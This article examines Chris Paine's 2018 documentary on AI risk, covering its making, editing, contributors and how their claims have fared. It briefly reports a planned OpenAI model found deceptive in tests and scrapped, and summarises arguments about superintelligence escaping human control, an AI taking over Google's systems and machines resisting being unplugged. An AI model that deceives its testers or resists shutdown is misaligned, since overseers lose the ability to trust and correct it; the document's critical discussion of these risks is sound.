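# "Do You Trust This Computer?": how Chris Paine's 2018 AI documentary was made, who speaks in it and how it was released

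## How did the film come to be made?

*Do You Trust This Computer?* is a 78-minute American documentary about the promise and danger of artificial intelligence (AI). Chris Paine directed it, and it premiered at the Regency Village Theatre in Los Angeles on 5 April 2018. The page for the film from its distributor, The Film Collaborative, credits 26 contributors, among them the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Jonathan Nolan, co-creator of the television series *Westworld*. They talk about what AI was already doing in medicine, work, war and elections, and what it might do later. Paine intercuts their comments with news footage, street interviews and clips from science-fiction films.

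Most of the contributors' hopes and fears depend on three ideas. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic harm to humanity's future, and several contributors worry that a superintelligence nobody can control would be one. Deep learning, the method behind much of AI's progress in the 2010s, means training many-layered networks of simple units on large amounts of data instead of programming explicit rules.

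Each unit in such a network combines the numbers it receives from other units and passes on a result. Training gradually adjusts the strength of the connections until the network's outputs improve. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research project, gives an example in the film, recorded in The Film Collaborative's *Do You Trust This Computer Dialogue List* (2018), a transcript of the film's speech and captions. Ng's team built a network running on about a thousand computers and fed it YouTube videos for a week. When they looked inside, they found that one unit had learned to respond to human faces and another to cats, though nobody had told the network to look for either. The technique makes people uneasy partly because engineers end up with a system that works but has no set of rules they could read and check.

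### From electric cars to computers

Paine grew up in Silicon Valley and ran technology businesses before he became known for his films. In 1984 he and a high-school classmate, Roger Gilbertson, founded Mondo-tronics, which designed an actuator (a part that turns a signal into movement) for the Mars Pathfinder mission and sold to the public as "The Robot Store". Ten years later Paine founded Internet Outfitters, which went public in 2000 as part of a larger firm, Commerce One. In *Interview with Writer/Director Chris Paine for 'Do You Trust this Computer'*, published on a festival website in December 2018, he told Vanessa McMahon that his route into film included making films with school friends and videos for business clients, a year of film school, temporary jobs in Hollywood, and training as an actor and improviser.

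Paine established himself as a director with two documentaries about electric cars, a technology he wanted to see succeed. *Who Killed the Electric Car?* (2006) is about the EV1, which General Motors produced and then withdrew. The film premiered at the Sundance festival, Sony Pictures Classics released it worldwide, and Paine received a Writers Guild of America nomination for documentary screenplay. *Revenge of the Electric Car* (2011) follows the electric car's comeback, as Tesla, Nissan and General Motors raced to sell a new generation of vehicles.

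Press accounts differ on which of the two films featured Musk, but the evidence points to the second, *Revenge of the Electric Car*. Musk's company Tesla was one of the carmakers Paine followed for it, and *Elon Musk*, the New York radio station WNYC's page of Musk's appearances, lists a joint conversation with Paine about the film on 14 October 2011, a week before it opened in the city. Paine therefore knew the AI film's most famous contributor years before making it, which must have helped, given how hard it was to get access.

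The Los Angeles Times' *'Do You Trust This Computer?' lays out a scary case* (2018) called the film "far more skeptical about technological progress" than its predecessors. Science fiction does link it to Paine's earlier work, though. He had also been an executive producer of *No Maps for These Territories*, a documentary about the science-fiction novelist William Gibson, and science fiction appears throughout the AI film.

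### Where the idea came from

Paine has given two accounts of how the film began. One is in the press kit, *Artificial Intelligence Documentary Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018), from Papercut Films, the production company, and Cinetic Media, the agent that sells the film's rights to distributors. In this account, Paine plugged a phone into a laptop about three years before the release, or around spring 2015, and for the first time saw the question "Do you trust this computer?" Phones show a prompt like this before they let a computer read their data. Paine was enthusiastic about technology, but the answer "was actually no".

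Paine gave the other version in *Q&A*, an interview with the student newspaper The Pitt News before a screening at the University of Pittsburgh. He said he had read the physicist Stephen Hawking on the existential threat of superintelligence and thought it unlikely: "What's he nervous about?" Paine already knew about Google and privacy, but little about superintelligence or how precisely algorithms could target political messages.

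These accounts are compatible, because Hawking gave his best-known warning in a BBC interview in December 2014, only a few months before the episode with the phone. But the prompt explains the title better than it explains the film. A phone owner who hesitates over that question is worried about personal data, and a film about personal data would not have needed Russell to discuss weapons or Musk to discuss the end of human control. Those parts follow more naturally from the reading of Hawking.

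In the film website's *Director's Statement* of August 2018, Paine wrote that after several films about technology improving the future, this one was to explore "the shadow side of tech" and the risks Hawking had called existential. The press kit lists questions about how fast the technology is accelerating, what it promises, whether the existential threats are real, and whether people can control what they have made. Paine put it more bluntly to McMahon: "what are smart people actually afraid of?"

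That last question affects how viewers should take the answers, because asking two dozen experts what frightens them reveals little about how likely they think each danger is or how many of their colleagues share the fear. But Paine told The Pitt News that he would ask contributors whether anything concerned them or whether it was all just hype, and that they would admit to being a little concerned. He found this telling because most of them believed in the technology and had built careers on it. Such admissions carry some weight because they go against the speakers' interests, but they are much weaker evidence than a survey of the field.

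### Getting the interviews

Paine called securing the interviews "by far the hardest part of this film". The producers did most of the arranging, which took weeks or months for each prominent contributor. One reason, Paine told The Pitt News, was that people at the top of the field were earning seven-figure salaries and had no room in their schedules. He said they also did not want to look overly cautious while governments were putting millions into AI programmes. He thought the pressure was greater for women, because those who had made their way into a mostly male field did not want a reputation as troublemakers. He gave particular credit to Rana el Kaliouby, who agreed to speak on camera while running Affectiva, a start-up whose software reads emotions from faces.

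If Paine is right about these pressures, they help explain who appears in the film, since they gave some of the people closest to the work reasons to stay away. Nolan, the technology journalist John Markoff and the writers James Barrat and Tim Urban, who make much of the film's argument, had no AI laboratory's funding to protect.

Paine told McMahon that the team recorded "hundreds of hours of interviews". They spent a year editing these down and set the unused material aside for future projects. Even two hundred hours would mean nearly eight hours for each of the 26 credited contributors, so the total probably includes interviews with people who were left out of the film, or scenes shot in hospitals, classrooms and laboratories. Less than one per cent of it can have reached the screen. A blog review of January 2019, *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2019), reports that Paine told a screening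 audience the material might have worked better as a series.

### The crew, and what a writer does on a film like this

Papercut Films, Paine's company in Culver City, California, produced the documentary. Rotten Tomatoes lists a different production company, Diamond Docs, which the press kit does not mention. How the two companies divided the work is not public. Tiffany Asakawa and Jessie Deeter were the producers, Thaddeus Wadleigh was the cinematographer, and Matter composed the music. Paul Crowder edited the film. Some credit lists include Lauren Saffa as a second editor, but the distributor lists only Crowder.

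Mark Monroe has the writing credit, although the film has no narrator and its contributors speak in their own words. The writer of an interview documentary does much of the work after filming, reading the transcripts, choosing which statements to keep and arranging them into a story, often by having one speaker finish a thought that another began. The writer also supplies the few words that have to be written, such as captions.

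The passage on how machines learn, for example, combines separate interviews into a single explanation. Ng starts to describe the Google Brain experiment. Musk breaks in with a definition of a neural network, and Urban explains how a baby's brain strengthens the pathways that lead to success. Ng returns with the term "deep learning", and the physicist Max Tegmark compares the method to the way a toddler learns before Ng gets to the cats. The dialogue list also records some of the thinking about rhythm, with a note for a "visual moment to give Elon a breath" after a dense stretch of Musk on Google's servers. There is no record of how much of this was the work of Monroe, Crowder or Paine.

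Monroe and Crowder had worked together before. Monroe wrote *Once in a Lifetime*, a football documentary that was Crowder's debut as a director, and both worked on Ron Howard's *Eight Days a Week*, about the Beatles. Monroe's other writing credits include *The Cove* and *Icarus*, which both won the Academy Award for best documentary feature. Earlier in his career, he wrote for CNN and worked on more than 200 hours of biographical television.

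Paine wanted the film to play in cinemas, and some of the hiring reflects that. One of the two sound mixers, Chris Jenkins, had won an Oscar for *Mad Max: Fury Road*. Paine told The Pitt News that he could play with the documentary form because so much of the AI story exists in the minds of science-fiction creators.

### When they made it

No shooting schedule is public, but the film's contents give a rough idea of when it was shot. A caption dates one scene to 28 July 2015, when AI researchers released an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. Paine tells that story largely through television news, so the caption is weak evidence of when he shot his own footage.

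The interviews are more useful for dating the filming. Markoff describes how a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind beat a European champion at the board game Go and then a Korean one, but he mentions no later match. The Korean match took place in March 2016. In May 2017 the program also beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie of China, which appears in the film only as a headline, so Markoff probably sat for the interview between those two matches. Urban talks about a computer's defeat of leading poker professionals, which happened in January 2017. Michal Kosinski, a Stanford researcher who studies what online behaviour reveals about people, puts Facebook's audience at "nearly two billion"; it passed two billion in June 2017. A long sequence on the 2016 American election includes footage of Donald Trump's swearing-in the following January.

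All this suggests that interviewing went on from 2016 into 2017 and that the year of editing began before the interviews were finished. Work continued almost until the premiere, since a card at the end dedicates the film to the memory of Hawking, who died on 14 March 2018, three weeks before the first screening.

The film's argument was evidently settled by then. On 17 March newspapers published a former employee's account of how Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had used Facebook users' data to target voters. The film has a substantial section on Cambridge Analytica but includes nothing from those disclosures, and Nolan still speaks of what the company "allegedly" did.

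### Money, and the name "Busy Child"

The film's budget and backers are not public. The press kit, the film's website and the distributor's credits name no investor. Paine and Asakawa hold the executive producer credit, which often goes to people who bring in money. Cinetic Media's services include film finance, but its announcement does not describe it as having financed this film. Musk paid for a weekend of free streaming just after the premiere, but that was a distribution cost and is not evidence that he invested in the production. Paine's only recorded comment on financing was a general one to McMahon about future projects, that there are "always the challenges of finding enlightened financing".

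The listing for *Do You Trust This Computer?* at Cinema Village, a New York cinema, has the words "Busy Child" next to the running time, where a cinema might print the name of a distributor or production company. Film-makers often set up a company for a single film to hold its contracts and rights, and Busy Child may have been one. However, no public company record connects the name with the film, and the published credits don't include it.

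The name very probably comes from Barrat. The first chapter of Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, a 2013 book about the dangers of advanced AI, is titled "The Busy Child", Barrat's name for a machine that keeps improving its own intelligence until it surpasses its makers. In a passage quoted on Goodreads, Barrat writes that the winner of an AI arms race will be the first "to confront the Busy Child". Neither Paine nor Barrat has publicly confirmed the link, but Barrat is one of the film's contributors, and the distributor's synopsis ends with the question of whether AI will "prove to be our final invention".

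## How does the film build its case?

*Do You Trust This Computer?* has no narrator, so viewers have to work out the connections from the order of the speakers and the clips between them. The film's dialogue list makes that order easy to follow. It divides the film into five consecutive reels, but these are technical divisions that audiences never notice, and the first reel stops in the middle of a television quiz.

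### From useful machines to lost jobs

The film opens with the line "You are my creator, but I am your master" from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. Paine seems to mean it fairly literally, since he told McMahon that Shelley was right and that people's creations often become their masters. After a quick montage of warnings and the title, a robot from *Terminator 2* crushes a human skull. Nolan then complains that Hollywood has cried wolf so often that the public has stopped listening.

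That complaint lets Paine distance himself from the science-fiction clips while still using them, usually when the subject changes. For example, the lumbering ED-209 from *RoboCop* introduces footage of real military robots, so viewers see the real machines with a fictional one fresh in their minds.

The film covers the benefits of AI early and briefly. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, who lost several relatives in car accidents, says automation could almost eliminate such deaths. Brian Herman, a brain surgeon, describes a computer that compares a patient's mammogram with a million others. The mood changes when Russell asks how a smarter machine could fail to be a better one, then says he came to find that view "a bit naïve".

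The rest of the reel is largely about Google and personal data. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, says no law dictates how companies may use the data they collect. The film then cuts to Markoff, who says, "That, to me, is at the heart of the trust issue." Markoff was presumably referring to something he had just said in his own interview, but the editing makes "that" refer to Kaplan's point. Much of the film joins separate interviews this way, so that the speakers seem to be having a conversation.

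Paine also breaks up the expert interviews with three short runs of street interviews. The first is about whether people love their computers, and they say they do. The other two, both in Reel Four, are about whether people trust them and whether a robot could be conscious. The questions move from affection to unease, though a handful of passers-by can't represent public opinion. One person complains about a phone that keeps asking to send information to Apple, a request close to the prompt that gave Paine his title.

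Reel Two begins with Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Barrat recalls that someone asked David Ferrucci, who led its development, whether Watson could think. Ferrucci replied, "does a submarine swim?" Barrat explains that a submarine goes farther and faster than a fish and carries a huge payload. The film then cuts to Ng's story about the network that learned to recognise cats, with a montage of cat videos. Barrat returns to say that people are building minds that will go farther and faster than ours, with a bigger payload, and adds, "And they won't be warm and fuzzy." His two remarks sound like parts of one thought, but placing Ng's story between them makes the second seem to be a warning about the cat-recognising network.

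The film also uses images to make its case. When Nolan says that disappearing jobs soon lead to violence, the film cuts to riots over the collapsed economies of southern Europe. Those riots followed a debt crisis, so they are not evidence about automation.

Gynaecologist Enrique Jacome describes a loss of skill that has already happened, which is better evidence than a forecast. He performs about 150 hysterectomies, nearly all with a surgical robot, and only about one open operation a year. "I don't remember how to open patients any more," he says. His example has little to do with AI, though, because a surgeon controls the robot throughout, and Shivon Zilis of the AI company OpenAI says just before this that such machines often contain little intelligence.

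### Friendly robots, then killer robots

Nolan closes Reel Two by predicting that AIs will be "fantastic at manipulating us". Reel Three opens with el Kaliouby showing emotion-reading software to a class of six-year-olds, who steer a toy robot by smiling and raising their eyebrows. She talks about health apps and cars. Nothing in the scene is alarming on its own, but viewers have just heard Nolan's prediction, and soon afterwards Barrat says that people who treat machines like children will "pay the price".

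The film treats Hiroshi Ishiguro, a roboticist at Osaka University, similarly. He presents Erica, a lifelike android with a programmed desire for recognition, and hopes such robots will keep elderly people and children company. Three speakers later, Russell discusses autonomous weapons and argues that it is a very easy step from a drone with a camera to one that chooses its own targets. In the August 2018 statement on the film's website, Paine called these weapons the film's "biggest concern".

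P. W. Singer, who writes about the future of war, offers the historical parallel. Before the First World War, Singer says, Arthur Conan Doyle wrote fiction about submarines blockading civilians, and the Royal Navy made fun of it. Britain and the United States found such attacks horrifying, and Singer says America entered the war because Germany used them. Then, five hours after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan, which meant sinking merchant ships without warning. Singer concludes that attitudes to technology, and even ethics, depend heavily on context.

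Paine uses the story mostly to vindicate science fiction. Singer says Conan Doyle "turned out to be right", and Nolan adds an old line about science fiction being a lie that tells the truth. But one correct prediction is little evidence for the others. The story is more relevant to the proposed ban on autonomous weapons, which comes up a few minutes later, and it raises a problem for the film there. If a country could drop its horror of submarine warfare in an afternoon, it might abandon a promise about autonomous weapons just as quickly.

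The answer depends partly on what a ban forbids. In 1941 the United States already had the submarines and the crews. A 1930 naval treaty restricted only how it could use them, by requiring submarines to get people to safety before sinking a merchant ship, and an order was enough to reverse that. A country that has never developed a weapon would need much longer to start using it. But if Russell is right that drones are only a short step from autonomous weapons, the comparison with submarines fits uncomfortably well, because any country with drones would be close to having the banned weapon.

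Singer's example doesn't show that bans are useless. In the Second World War, European armies held large stocks of poison gas but did not use them against each other on the battlefield. Fear of retaliation probably mattered more than the treaty. Paine told McMahon that he favoured a ban on autonomous weapons even if it failed, because it would expose the menace and help people prepare.

The reel ends with the open letter of 28 July 2015, which the editing confuses with an earlier one. Newsreaders report a call to ban killer robots. Tegmark then describes "this open letter" as an appeal to researchers to work towards beneficial intelligence instead of "pure undirected intelligence". His description fits the earlier letter, on research priorities, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation working on risks from powerful technology, had released in January 2015. Viewers could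 easily conclude that thousands of researchers had signed a single letter about both subjects.

### Superintelligence and a surgeon's doubts

Reel Four opens at a private dinner held by the Future of Life Institute, where Russell tells the guests that AI's present road "heads off a cliff". The film then uses games to lead up to superintelligence. Russell describes a DeepMind system that learned dozens of Atari games from only the screen and the score. Markoff then discusses Go, and Urban discusses poker. Urban talks about "it" becoming the best player of both games and wrapping "its tentacles" around each new skill. But the Go and poker programs came from different laboratories, and neither could play the other's game.

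Paine returns to Herman after the speakers discuss losing control of such machines and passers-by say whether they trust their computers. The surgeon is treating a woman with a brain aneurysm, a weak spot in an artery that has swollen and could burst. He threads a fine coil into the swelling so that blood will clot around the coil and seal off the aneurysm. Herman says patients want to look him in the eye and know they can trust him. This patient isn't especially worried, partly because she has confidence in him.

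When the coil won't settle during the operation, Herman says, "An AI might know exactly what to do here." He explains afterwards that he couldn't be sure the coil would stay in place and, with "maybe 20% risk of a very bad situation", he "elected to just bring her back". It isn't clear whether he means waking her or having her return another day, and viewers never learn how she did.

Herman is bothered by how he made the decision. He agonised for ten minutes over his relationship with the patient and how difficult it was for her to come in, when he believes he should have considered only the safest route to success. He says a computer feels nothing: "I want to be AI in this case." He thinks the sympathy that helps a patient trust her surgeon also clouded his judgement.

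It's a very good scene, but the comparison is unfair to the surgeon. Herman is measuring himself against an imaginary machine that has no doubts. A real machine would have had to estimate the same risk from the same uncertain evidence. It also isn't obvious that he was wrong to consider how hard another procedure would be for the patient, since she would have to go through it.

A machine whose only goal was to seal the aneurysm as safely as possible would ignore everything else. Russell warns about this earlier, using the example of an AI that sets out to cure cancer in a way that conflicts with other things people value. Nobody in the film connects the two examples. Herman instead wonders whether a machine could be compassionate or conscious, which leads into the last vox pop.

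Hod Lipson of Columbia University follows with a robot that taught itself to walk. When Lipson's team cut off one of its legs, it took about a day to learn to limp. Lipson suggests that "there's something else going on" in such machines besides programming. Horvitz then compares today's AI to the Wright brothers' first flight and expects machines beyond human control in about 65 years.

At the start of Reel Five, Kaplan rejects the idea of a conscious robot, saying "There is no such thing." This is one of the few places where the editing presents contributors as disagreeing. The disagreement is brief, because Kaplan then says that machines are "natural psychopaths", which gives viewers another reason to worry.

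### How four speakers turn a market crash into rogue AI

Kaplan's example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and then recovered most of the loss within the hour. The film leaves out the recovery. It explains the crash through a run of short statements:

- Kaplan says computers were initiating more than 60 per cent of trades.
- Justin Wisz, another contributor, says algorithms responded to algorithms and the effect compounded.
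- Nolan says no regulator can adapt quickly enough to AI in the financial system.
- Wisz calls it "the type of AI run amok that scares people".
- Kaplan says that machines with a goal "will relentlessly pursue that goal".
- Kosinski says that even the people who create AI don't fully understand it.

Together these statements describe an AI that nobody understood pursuing a goal until it wrecked the market, though none of the four speakers says that. Wisz comes closest, but his explanation is that programs set each other off. Kosinski is talking about systems with "millions of elements", which fits deep learning much better than the trading software of 2010.

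CleanTechnica's April 2018 review, *Open the Pod Bay Doors, HAL*, made a similar objection. It argued that the programs might have been following simple instructions to sell at the first sign of trouble, and that a human trader had tricked them into all selling at once. The reviewer suggested calling this "Artificial Stupidity".

The journalist Hannes Grassegger then describes Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from the messages people sent it, and within 24 hours hostile users had taught it to post racist abuse, so Microsoft took it offline.

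### Was Cambridge Analytica's software the work of "a professor at Stanford"?

The election passage follows from Nolan's remark that AI "won't have to actually be that smart" to disrupt civilisation. Kosinski says the AI behind Facebook's newsfeed has the task of keeping users engaged, and Nolan blames Facebook for destroying any shared view of reality. Paine then turns to Cambridge Analytica and shows its chief executive, Alexander Nix, boasting of having four or five thousand data points on every American adult.

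Nolan says the company "allegedly" used AI to push through Brexit and Donald Trump's victory. He adds that, "if we believe the hype", these events are connected to software "created by a professor at Stanford". The next shot shows Kosinski at Stanford.

This is wrong about Kosinski, and Grassegger, who contributed to the film, had already published a more accurate account. *Cambridge Analytica exposed* (2016), which he wrote with Mikael Krogerus, explains that Kosinski did the research as a doctoral student at Cambridge. A fellow student, David Stillwell, had launched a Facebook app that gave people personality tests and asked permission to use their profiles. By comparing the test results with the profiles, the researchers learned to predict people's traits from the pages they "liked". An average of 68 likes was enough to tell Democrats from Republicans with 85 per cent accuracy.

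In early 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, an assistant professor of psychology at Cambridge, asked for access to the data on behalf of a company he initially wouldn't name. The company was SCL, Cambridge Analytica's parent. Kosinski looked it up, found that it specialised in influencing elections, came to suspect that Kogan was copying the method, and broke off contact.

Kogan built an app of his own. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, reported in its final letter to Parliament that Kogan's company signed a contract with SCL in June 2014 to supply Facebook data or models based on it (ICO, 2020). The app collected information about its roughly 300,000 users and their Facebook friends, perhaps 87 million people in all by Facebook's estimate. The data that reached SCL eventually covered about 30 million American voters.

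The film never mentions Kogan, so Kosinski gets the blame for a system he had refused to help with. Nolan's qualifier, "If we believe the hype", casts doubt on how much the software achieved, but not on who created it. Kosinski says in the film that he described the technique in 2013 and warned against it, but viewers don't hear that he turned Kogan away.

Kosinski has defended himself more fully elsewhere. "I did not build the bomb," he told Grassegger. "I only showed that it exists." In Times Higher Education's *Michal Kosinski*, he compared himself to someone warning that a flu virus is deadly. This defense is a good answer to the charge that he made the software, but it is less convincing about the method, because publishing a way to infer personality from likes made it easier to copy, and Grassegger and Krogerus reported that SCL had learned of the method through Kogan.

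The passage is also weak on Brexit. The ICO concluded that Kogan's data could not have played a part in the referendum because it concerned American voters. Cambridge Analytica appears to have done a little work for the campaign group Leave.EU, analysing membership data from the UK Independence Party, so Nolan's phrase "supposed client" has some basis. Byline Times (2020) objected that the ICO's letter was limited in scope and that Brexit supporters were presenting it as proof that nobody had done anything wrong. The complaint about the coverage is reasonable, but it doesn't affect the finding about Kogan's data.

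The regulator suspected that some of the data had contributed to Trump's campaign, but couldn't establish which data, if any, went into a particular campaign. It found that SCL mostly used standard methods and freely available software, and that SCL's predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside the original data. Some of the company's staff doubted its public claims. Its marketing claim of 5,000 data points per person, which is similar to the one Nix makes in the film, also looked exaggerated.

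Kogan was blunter. AdExchanger's *Kogan* reported that he told a Senate subcommittee that if the company wanted to match Facebook advertisements to people's personalities, "what they did was stupid". Kogan had an obvious interest in playing the affair down. But Kosinski told Andrews (2018) that psychological targeting works. His research with Sandra Matz found that matching advertisements to personality could bring up to 63 per cent more clicks, though getting someone to click on a product is much easier than changing a vote. There is no good evidence that Cambridge Analytica decided either result, so Nolan's word "hype" is probably accurate.

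### "Our breaking coverage"

The film didn't break the Cambridge Analytica story, although Paine's August 2018 statement refers to "our breaking coverage of election tampering by companies like Cambridge Analytica". In December 2015, *Fortune* published *Ted Cruz’s Secret Weapon* (Leswing, 2015), about a data company working inside the senator's presidential campaign. Grassegger and Krogerus published their investigation a year later. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Investigator* (2019) describes how Carole Cadwalladr of *The Observer* took up the subject in February 2017 and spent a year persuading a former insider, Christopher Wylie, to speak publicly.

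Wylie's account came out in March 2018, too late for the film. Owen (2018) summarised its main revelation, that Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from more than 50 million Facebook accounts without users' permission, through Kogan's app. The press kit from Cinetic Media and Papercut Films doesn't mention Cambridge Analytica, which suggests the film-makers didn't think they had a scoop.

Paine's team chose the subject before most people had heard of the company. Even a senior Facebook employee in Europe told the Columbia Journalism Review writer that the name was new to her in spring 2018. The film was early for a documentary, but its account depends heavily on a 2016 article, as retold by one of the article's authors and its main interviewee.

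### One danger or several?

By this point the film has moved from drones to superintelligence to Facebook without an obvious connection between them. One promising link is the idea of a system that pursues its goal regardless of the side effects. The Los Angeles Times critic thought the link was the attempt to build machines that imitate human intuition and personality, which is less promising because it fits Erica better than the flash crash.

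Kosinski applies this idea to Facebook's newsfeed. The AI's goal was to maximise engagement. It succeeded, and fake news spread even though Facebook's engineers disliked it. Russell's cancer-curing machine and the AI in Musk's comparison with road-builders and an anthill have the same problem. These examples support a real argument that if engineers can't give a newsfeed a simple goal without causing unintended harm, they should worry about giving goals to something far more capable.

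However, viewers have to put that argument together themselves. Superintelligence comes in Reel Four and the newsfeed in Reel Five, so they hear the prediction before the best evidence for it. Nolan then introduces present-day AI as a separate problem, one that doesn't require much intelligence. The argument also needs a reason why people couldn't switch off a dangerous system, as Microsoft did with Tay. Sean Gourley, who runs the AI company Primer, gives one briefly near the end, saying that a system spread across the planet would be hard to unplug.

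Many of the other examples don't fit the pattern. Tay went wrong because people deliberately taught it to. With Cambridge Analytica, autonomous weapons and lost jobs, the technology may work as its owners intend, and the problem is their intentions. Laws and treaties could address that even if nobody built a superintelligence. The film mostly connects these dangers by showing them one after another.

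The film's main proposal, merging with AI, is aimed only at superintelligence and would do little about drones or political advertising. Musk says people must merge with AI or "be left behind". Between his statements, el Kaliouby observes that phones already remember numbers for us. Her point is modest, but its placement makes it seem to support Musk's much more radical idea.

The closing caption calls AI a multi-billion dollar industry "with almost no regulations". That is now out of date in Europe. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

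## Who speaks in the film, and how have their claims held up?

The distributor's page for *Do You Trust This Computer?* lists the 26 contributors alphabetically, without their occupations. Most of the occupations below come from CleanTechnica's review. The numbers count speaking turns, which are separately labelled passages of speech in the film's dialogue list, and total 216.

| Occupation | Contributors and speaking turns | Total |
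|---|---|---|
| Researchers and inventors | Stuart Russell 21, Michal Kosinski 12, Jerry Kaplan 9, Max Tegmark 9, Hiroshi Ishiguro 8, Andrew Ng 8, David Ferrucci 5, Eric Horvitz 5, Ray Kurzweil 4, Hod Lipson 4 | 85 |
| Company founders and executives | Sean Gourley 14, Elon Musk 13, Rana el Kaliouby 9, Shivon Zilis 4, D. Scott Phoenix 2, Sebastian Thrun 2, Justin Wisz 2 | 46 |
| Writers and journalists | James Barrat 9, Hannes Grassegger 9, John Markoff 9, Tim Urban 4 | 31 |
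| Television writer | Jonathan Nolan 28 | 28 |
| Doctors | Brian Herman 16, Enrique Jacome 2 | 18 |
| Defence specialists | Peter Singer 6, Christine Fox 2 | 8 |

The Peter Singer in the film is P. W. Singer, who wrote *Wired for War*, not the philosopher. Fox had been acting deputy secretary of defence in the Obama administration. She, el Kaliouby and Zilis are the only women, and together they have 15 of the speaking turns, about 7 per cent. Two more people, Selmer Bringsjord and someone labelled only as Smolan, speak once each in the opening montage but aren't in the credits. Bringsjord says that the machines will "eventually be killing us". This is as extreme as anything in the film, and he gives no reason for it.

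Speaking turns are a rough measure, because a turn can be one sentence or a long story, but they don't match the film's billing. Apple TV's page for *Do You Trust This Computer?* lists Musk, Nolan and Kurzweil as the stars. Nolan speaks most often, with more than twice as many turns as Musk, but Kurzweil has only four turns, totaling about 90 words. The press release from Cinetic Media and Papercut Films names six contributors, including Zilis and Ishiguro, but omits Russell, who makes more of the technical argument than anyone else.

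### Russell on weapons and objectives

Russell co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI. In the film he calls autonomous weapons "by their nature weapons of mass destruction", because no human has to guide each one. An army needs a soldier for every rifle, and soldiers can refuse, but one person could launch as many autonomous weapons as he could afford. This is a good argument about cheap drones, but it doesn't apply to every autonomous weapon, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself.

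By November 2026 Russell was making a similar argument about open-weight models, AI systems that anyone can download and alter. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) reported his view that within a year these models might be powerful enough to pose that kind of threat, because users could remove the safeguards and use them to create biological weapons. Nobody can contain software once it has spread, so he suggested building chips with a lock that their owners couldn't remove.

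His other main concern is a machine pursuing the wrong objective, as in his example of the AI that sets out to cure cancer. He returned to the subject in October 2026, after tests showed that a model OpenAI had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra was deceptive and the company scrapped it. "I think it's about time," he said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

A Ukrainian account of that interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), gives more of Russell's reasoning. In what he calls the standard model of AI, a person specifies a result, such as winning at chess or getting to the airport, and the machine works out how to achieve it. That worked in laboratories, because designers can foresee most of what a robot might do if it can only move around a building. But nobody can list in advance everything that a system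 with wide powers in the real world should leave alone. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king whose food turned to gold because he had wished for everything he touched to do so.

Russell now regrets introducing the term "value alignment" in 2014, because it encouraged people to aim for machines that know exactly what humans want, which he considers unattainable. He prefers machines that remain uncertain about their goals. Such a machine would have a reason to ask before acting and to let people switch it off, because it could learn something about what they want from their objections. Russell co-founded a research centre at Berkeley in 2016 to work on problems like this, but the film leaves out his solution, and the only specific remedies it offers for superintelligence are Musk's.

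Russell also answers people who think superintelligence is too far off to worry about. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine" (the dialogue list has "moonshot", evidently a mistake). Leo Szilard read this the next morning, got annoyed, and soon conceived of a nuclear chain reaction. Russell says three or four breakthroughs of that size might be enough to produce superintelligent machines.

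The story is a good reason to distrust an expert who says "never", but it is less useful for judging how long something will take. Szilard had the idea in 1933, physicists discovered uranium fission only in 1938, and the first controlled chain reaction came in December 1942.

Russell has become more alarmed about the companies since the film. In February 2026 he told an interviewer in New Delhi that the heads of the main AI companies wanted to disarm but couldn't do so alone because their investors would fire them (The Jakarta Post, *AI arms race risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, 2026).

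### Musk, Zilis and the case for merging

Musk's most specific claim is that DeepMind's AI has "administrator-level access to Google's servers" to save energy, and that a small software update could let it take over Google's whole system. This is probably a large exaggeration. DeepMind announced in 2016 that it had reduced the energy Google used for cooling its data centres, but the software then only recommended settings, which human operators applied. DeepMind gave it direct control of the cooling, under supervision, only in 2018, and controlling pumps and fans is far more limited than being able to read everyone's data.

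He also overstates what DeepMind's game-playing system could do, saying it "can win at any game" and could already beat all the original Atari games. In DeepMind's 2015 paper, the system came close to or exceeded a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 games, and it made no progress in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must do many things correctly before scoring. Russell's comparison to a newborn baby who plays 40 games at a superhuman level by late afternoon is no more accurate. The system trained separately for each game, on the equivalent of about 38 days of play.

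Musk had a personal interest in how people saw DeepMind. He had invested in it before Google bought it in 2014, and in 2015 he co-founded OpenAI, partly as a counterweight to Google. OpenAI was pursuing much the same kind of AI he warns about in the film. He left its board in February 2018, weeks before the premiere. By then he had also co-founded Neuralink to connect brains to computers. The technology news site GeekWire pointed out that Neuralink was the business behind his advice to merge with AI.

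Zilis had related interests. CleanTechnica lists her as a director at OpenAI, and from 2017 she also worked for Tesla and Neuralink. In the film she says that people take in a lot of information through their eyes but their output is "very, very, very low", so they need better ways to interact with AI, which is the problem Neuralink existed to solve. Musk speaks next and says AI must be "Us". Zilis sounds like an independent expert supporting him, and nobody in the film mentions that both worked for the same company.

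The argument could still be right. Its main weakness is that a faster connection to a machine doesn't change the machine's objective. If Russell is right that objectives are hard to specify, an AI could be given the wrong one, and connecting it to a person's brain wouldn't make it safer.

Musk's best contribution is the anthill comparison. "AI doesn't have to be evil to destroy humanity," he says. People who build a road over an anthill don't hate ants, and an AI with a goal might destroy humanity just as casually if people were in the way. This is close to Russell's point about curing cancer. But a sceptic would dispute the comparison's assumptions that the AI would be as far beyond people as people are beyond ants, and that nobody had managed to make it care about people.

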